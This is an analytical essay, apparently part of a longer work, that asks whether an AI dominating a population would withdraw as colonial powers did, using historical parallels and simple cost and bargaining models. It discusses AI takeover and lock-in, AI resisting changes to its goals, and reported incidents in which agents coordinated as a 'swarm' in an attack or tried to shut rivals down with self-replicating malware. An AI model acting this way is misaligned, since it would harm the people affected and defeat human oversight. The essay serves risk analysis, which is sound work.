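If all three statements are true, the AI stays permanently. This is an argument by analogy, with no data to test it, because no AI system has ruled a population. Experiments on current AI agents bear on parts of the argument, but those agents are far weaker and were doing small tasks.

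### Whether colonial powers left because of costs at home

Algeria fits the first statement well, and Kenya fits it if the cost includes revolts and scandals that ministers only expected. The other cases fit less well. France stayed in Indochina for five years after most French people with an opinion wanted the war to end, and left only after losing at Dien Bien Phu. Britain left Malaya mainly because a friendly elected government would protect most of what it valued there. In Cyprus, Britain needed only bases, and Greece and Turkey had already agreed on independence. The Soviet Union decided to leave Afghanistan, and Indonesia offered East Timor a vote, before either had held free elections.

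Pressure at home was therefore one reason among several for withdrawal. A dominating AI would have no public to satisfy, but it could still withdraw because it failed to suppress resistance, received a good offer or gained little from ruling.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* is an online essay that collects historical parallels for thirteen risks from superintelligent AI. It argues more broadly that a smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and locks in a system that nobody else can undo. Its author later agreed that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defence. The colonial withdrawals are partial counterexamples, because weaker peoples regained sovereignty.

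### Costs that would remain

If resistance fighters destroyed a hundred of an AI's drones, the loss would cause none of the quarrels at home that Mack considered decisive. The AI would only have to replace the drones, so it would avoid much of what hurt France in Algeria.

The AI's machines would still need electricity, repairs and spare parts, and saboteurs could cut power lines. If the AI needed people to run mines or power stations, they could refuse to work. Machines guarding a city would also be unavailable for other tasks, so an AI with very productive uses for them could give up a lot by keeping a garrison, even if it could easily build more machines.

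Rival AI systems might impose the largest burden on a ruling AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities leapt ahead very suddenly, since otherwise other states could roughly keep up. By extension, gradual progress would probably leave several AI systems of similar strength. A ruling AI would then face the problem that Foreign Office officials saw in Kenya, where disorder could tie down troops that Britain needed elsewhere. A rival might also arm the resistance, as China armed the Viet Minh.

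But rivals can also settle their differences without consulting the people affected, as Greece and Turkey did over Cyprus. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. If so, rival AIs might divide territory and avoid most of the losses from competing for it.

### Whether many agents would act as one

A dominating AI might consist of many copies running at once. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* predicts that developers will make many copies of any AI with general human-level abilities and let the copies share what they learn. People would then be dealing with a "collective AGI".

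Current agents often coordinate without being told to. In the experiments in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save results in a shared store. When an agent saw in a list that another had saved something, it read the entry in 493 of 501 runs. According to the paper, different instructions might have produced less coordination.

The attack on Hugging Face is a more worrying example. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents called themselves a "swarm" and that one reasoned it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop or report the attack. But an agent was unlikely to find the group's message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so agents that might have objected may never have known about it. OpenAI also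 believes that training agents to take direction from other agents made them more deferential.

Agents can turn on each other just as readily. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents slightly different goals in a shared codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware. Similar training evidently does not guarantee unity among agents with incompatible instructions.

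Copies of an AI with identical goals can still conflict if those goals refer to the agent that holds them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes between wanting users to be pleased and wanting to please them oneself. Two copies that each want to please users themselves are competitors, unless each regards the other as itself. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) treats as an open question whether AI agents will, or should, draw a strict line between themselves and others.

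Agents built on different models may disagree more than agents that share one. DigiconAsia, a regional technology news site, reports that one simulated society of AI agents, all running on the same model, approved 98 per cent of 58 proposed policies, while a society of mixed models rejected 37 per cent. But a society running only on Grok 4.1 Fast rejected about 20 per cent, so sharing a model does not always produce consensus.

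It is unclear whether disagreement among AI agents would help the people under AI rule. The French officers who rebelled in 1961 wanted to keep Algeria, and a dissenting group of agents might likewise want harsher rule. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents trained to behave well individually can still do unethical or illegal things as a team, so good behaviour by each agent would not be enough. Disagreement would at least make control harder to maintain, since the AI would have to watch its own copies as well as the population.

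Division among AI systems is probably more useful for preventing AI domination than for ending it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) recommends building AI systems with different architectures so that it is harder for them to combine against people. He cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate.

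### The decision to leave when ruling costs nothing

In the earlier model of costs and stakes, the pessimist's ruler can be represented as having a cost of fighting, c, and a holding cost, g, of zero. With a yearly benefit b of 8 and a discount rate r of 0.05, the stake V is 8/0.05, or 160. If the yearly chance of victory h is 0.3, continuing the war is worth W = (0.3 × 160)/0.35, or about 137. The table compares this with other invented cases.

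| Ruler | b | h | c | g | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial government with a successful army and a high holding cost | 8 | 0.3 | 8 | 6 | 40 | 11 |
| AI with no costs | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 137 |
| AI with modest material costs | 8 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 140 | 114 |
| AI with no costs and little use for ruling | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 17 |

An AI with no costs would leave during a war only if the exit offer, L, were worth more than 137, and after victory only if it were worth more than 160. An offer of 30, which was enough for the colonial government, would fail. If the AI also kept drawing half its usual benefit from the territory during the fighting, c would be −4 and W would rise to about 149. If a rival raised c to 8 and g to 6, the AI would be in the same position as the colonial government, despite having no voters.

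The last row shows that if the AI gained little from ruling people, even a modest offer would be enough, although it lost nothing by ruling them. The third statement in the pessimist's argument is therefore false as a general rule. Whether it holds for a particular AI depends on what that AI wants and what people can offer it.

People might have little to offer. Goldstein uses a standard model of bargaining in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and a war would destroy a fraction d of it. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it expects p(1 − d) from war, so people could keep at most 1 − p(1 − d) by agreement. If p is 0.99, people could keep up to about 21 per cent if war would destroy a fifth of the pot, but only about 2 per cent if it would destroy a hundredth. He applies the model only to AI of roughly human-level power, because conflict destroys less as the gap in power grows. He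 compares conflict across a very large gap to humans stepping on anthills.

A good exit offer would therefore have to include something the AI could not take by force. Britain wanted trade and bases in Malaya, and a friendly government could supply these more cheaply than a resentful colony. An AI might similarly value willing cooperation, or have aims that people could help it fulfil. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain more from trade. That would probably work better before an AI dominated people than afterwards, when it could take what they produced.

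Both sides would also have to trust the agreement. A withdrawing AI might fear that people would build a rival or switch it off. Goldstein points out that a bargain over an off-switch itself shifts power, which makes compromise unusually difficult. If leaving exposed the AI to destruction, L could be negative. The binding commitments that DiGiovanni discusses might let an AI make a credible promise not to return, but people would still need a way to bind themselves.

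### Why outlasting the ruler would fail

The FLN could wait in Tunisia and Morocco while each year of war added to the burden on France. Outlasting an enemy works when the war becomes more than the enemy can bear. If war placed no burden on an AI, another year of resistance would only delay the benefits of the AI's victory, while the resistance would still have to find food, recruits and hiding places.

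In the model's original starting position, a colonial government expects to win in five years and has an exit offer worth 30. It prefers to leave once resistance has stretched the expected length of the war to just over six years. An AI with no costs would accept the same offer only if resistance stretched the expected length to about 87 years.

An AI might also discount the future less than a government does. If r were 0.01, V would be 800, and even a war expected to last 87 years would be worth about 429 to the AI. If an offer of 30 represented a yearly income of 1.5, its value would also rise, but only to 150.

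Time could also strengthen the AI. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more powerful as developers use more data and computation, and perhaps as the systems improve themselves. People deciding whether to inform for the AI would notice this, and if they believed it would never leave, they would have no reason to hedge as many colonial subjects did.

Survival might still be worth the effort because a rival could appear or the AI could malfunction. Lithuania's chance at independence came almost forty years after the partisans' defeat, when the Soviet government changed.

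### How an AI might treat the people it ruled

Politics at home affected how colonial powers ruled as well as how long they stayed. Scandals such as the one over the Hola massacre limited their methods only weakly, but a dominating AI would not face even those limits.

Enemies sometimes restrain themselves because each can retaliate. Goldstein represents this as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its methods, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Both sides do best under mutual restraint, but restraint is worthwhile for each only if it expects the other to do the same. He argues that AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, so people could offer them nothing equivalent in return for sparing human civilians and cities. Colonial subjects also had little power to retaliate against the metropole,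 which made public opinion there more important as a limit on the army. People under a dominating AI might be protected by neither the threat of retaliation nor public opinion.

Rulers who no longer needed people's work might treat them even worse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which human elites own advanced AI and robots and might eventually see no reason for most people to exist. His closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, not the late colonial period.

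This matters for the last row of the table. An AI that gained little from ruling people might still want their land or electricity, and could take these by driving the people out. Gaining little from ruling therefore favours withdrawal only if the AI has no better use for what it would give up, or cares what happens to the people.

But an AI would also lack one reason for brutality, the wish to save its own soldiers' lives. If it could replace its machines cheaply, it could send them to search a building instead of shelling it, though whether it did would depend on its aims.

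### Whether the AI's aims would change

Several colonial and authoritarian powers withdrew after a change of leader. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a ruler willing to leave takes power. The average wait is then 50 years, and the policy of staying has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, the policy has a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long.

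Writers on the long-term future use the term "lock-in" for arrangements that could last a very long time because nobody can change them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI supporters with permanent loyalty could let a regime or a set of values persist. A human dictator's supporters grow old, quarrel and raise children with different opinions, but developers can copy an AI system exactly. *How to Count AIs* explains that an AI might also resist changes to its goals because it could foresee that it would then be less likely to achieve its current ones.

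Perfect copying does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same if each AI system helps to build a more capable successor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use advanced AI to trample on them. It points out that developers already struggle to steer AI behaviour reliably, and that making the intended behaviour last through many generations of systems would presumably be harder. A dominating AI would have the same problem with its successors, although a sufficiently capable one might solve it.

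*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doubts that an advanced AI would pursue a single fixed aim. Language models get most of their values from texts by people with very different goals, and the paper argues that an intelligent system needs this variety to adapt to an unpredictable world. If so, a dominating AI might keep reconsidering whether to rule. But human texts also contain many defences of conquest, and an AI with varied values could still have no internal disagreement about staying in charge.

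Fixed aims could also make withdrawal more likely. Colonial governments could not bind their successors, so neither loyalists nor insurgents could fully trust their promises. An AI whose aims reliably included handing back power on a set date would be more trustworthy than any of those governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers locking in principles such as respect for state sovereignty, but warns that the same technique could lock in malicious ones. Developers would have to build in the commitment to hand back power before the AI became dominant, because afterwards nobody could make it accept one.
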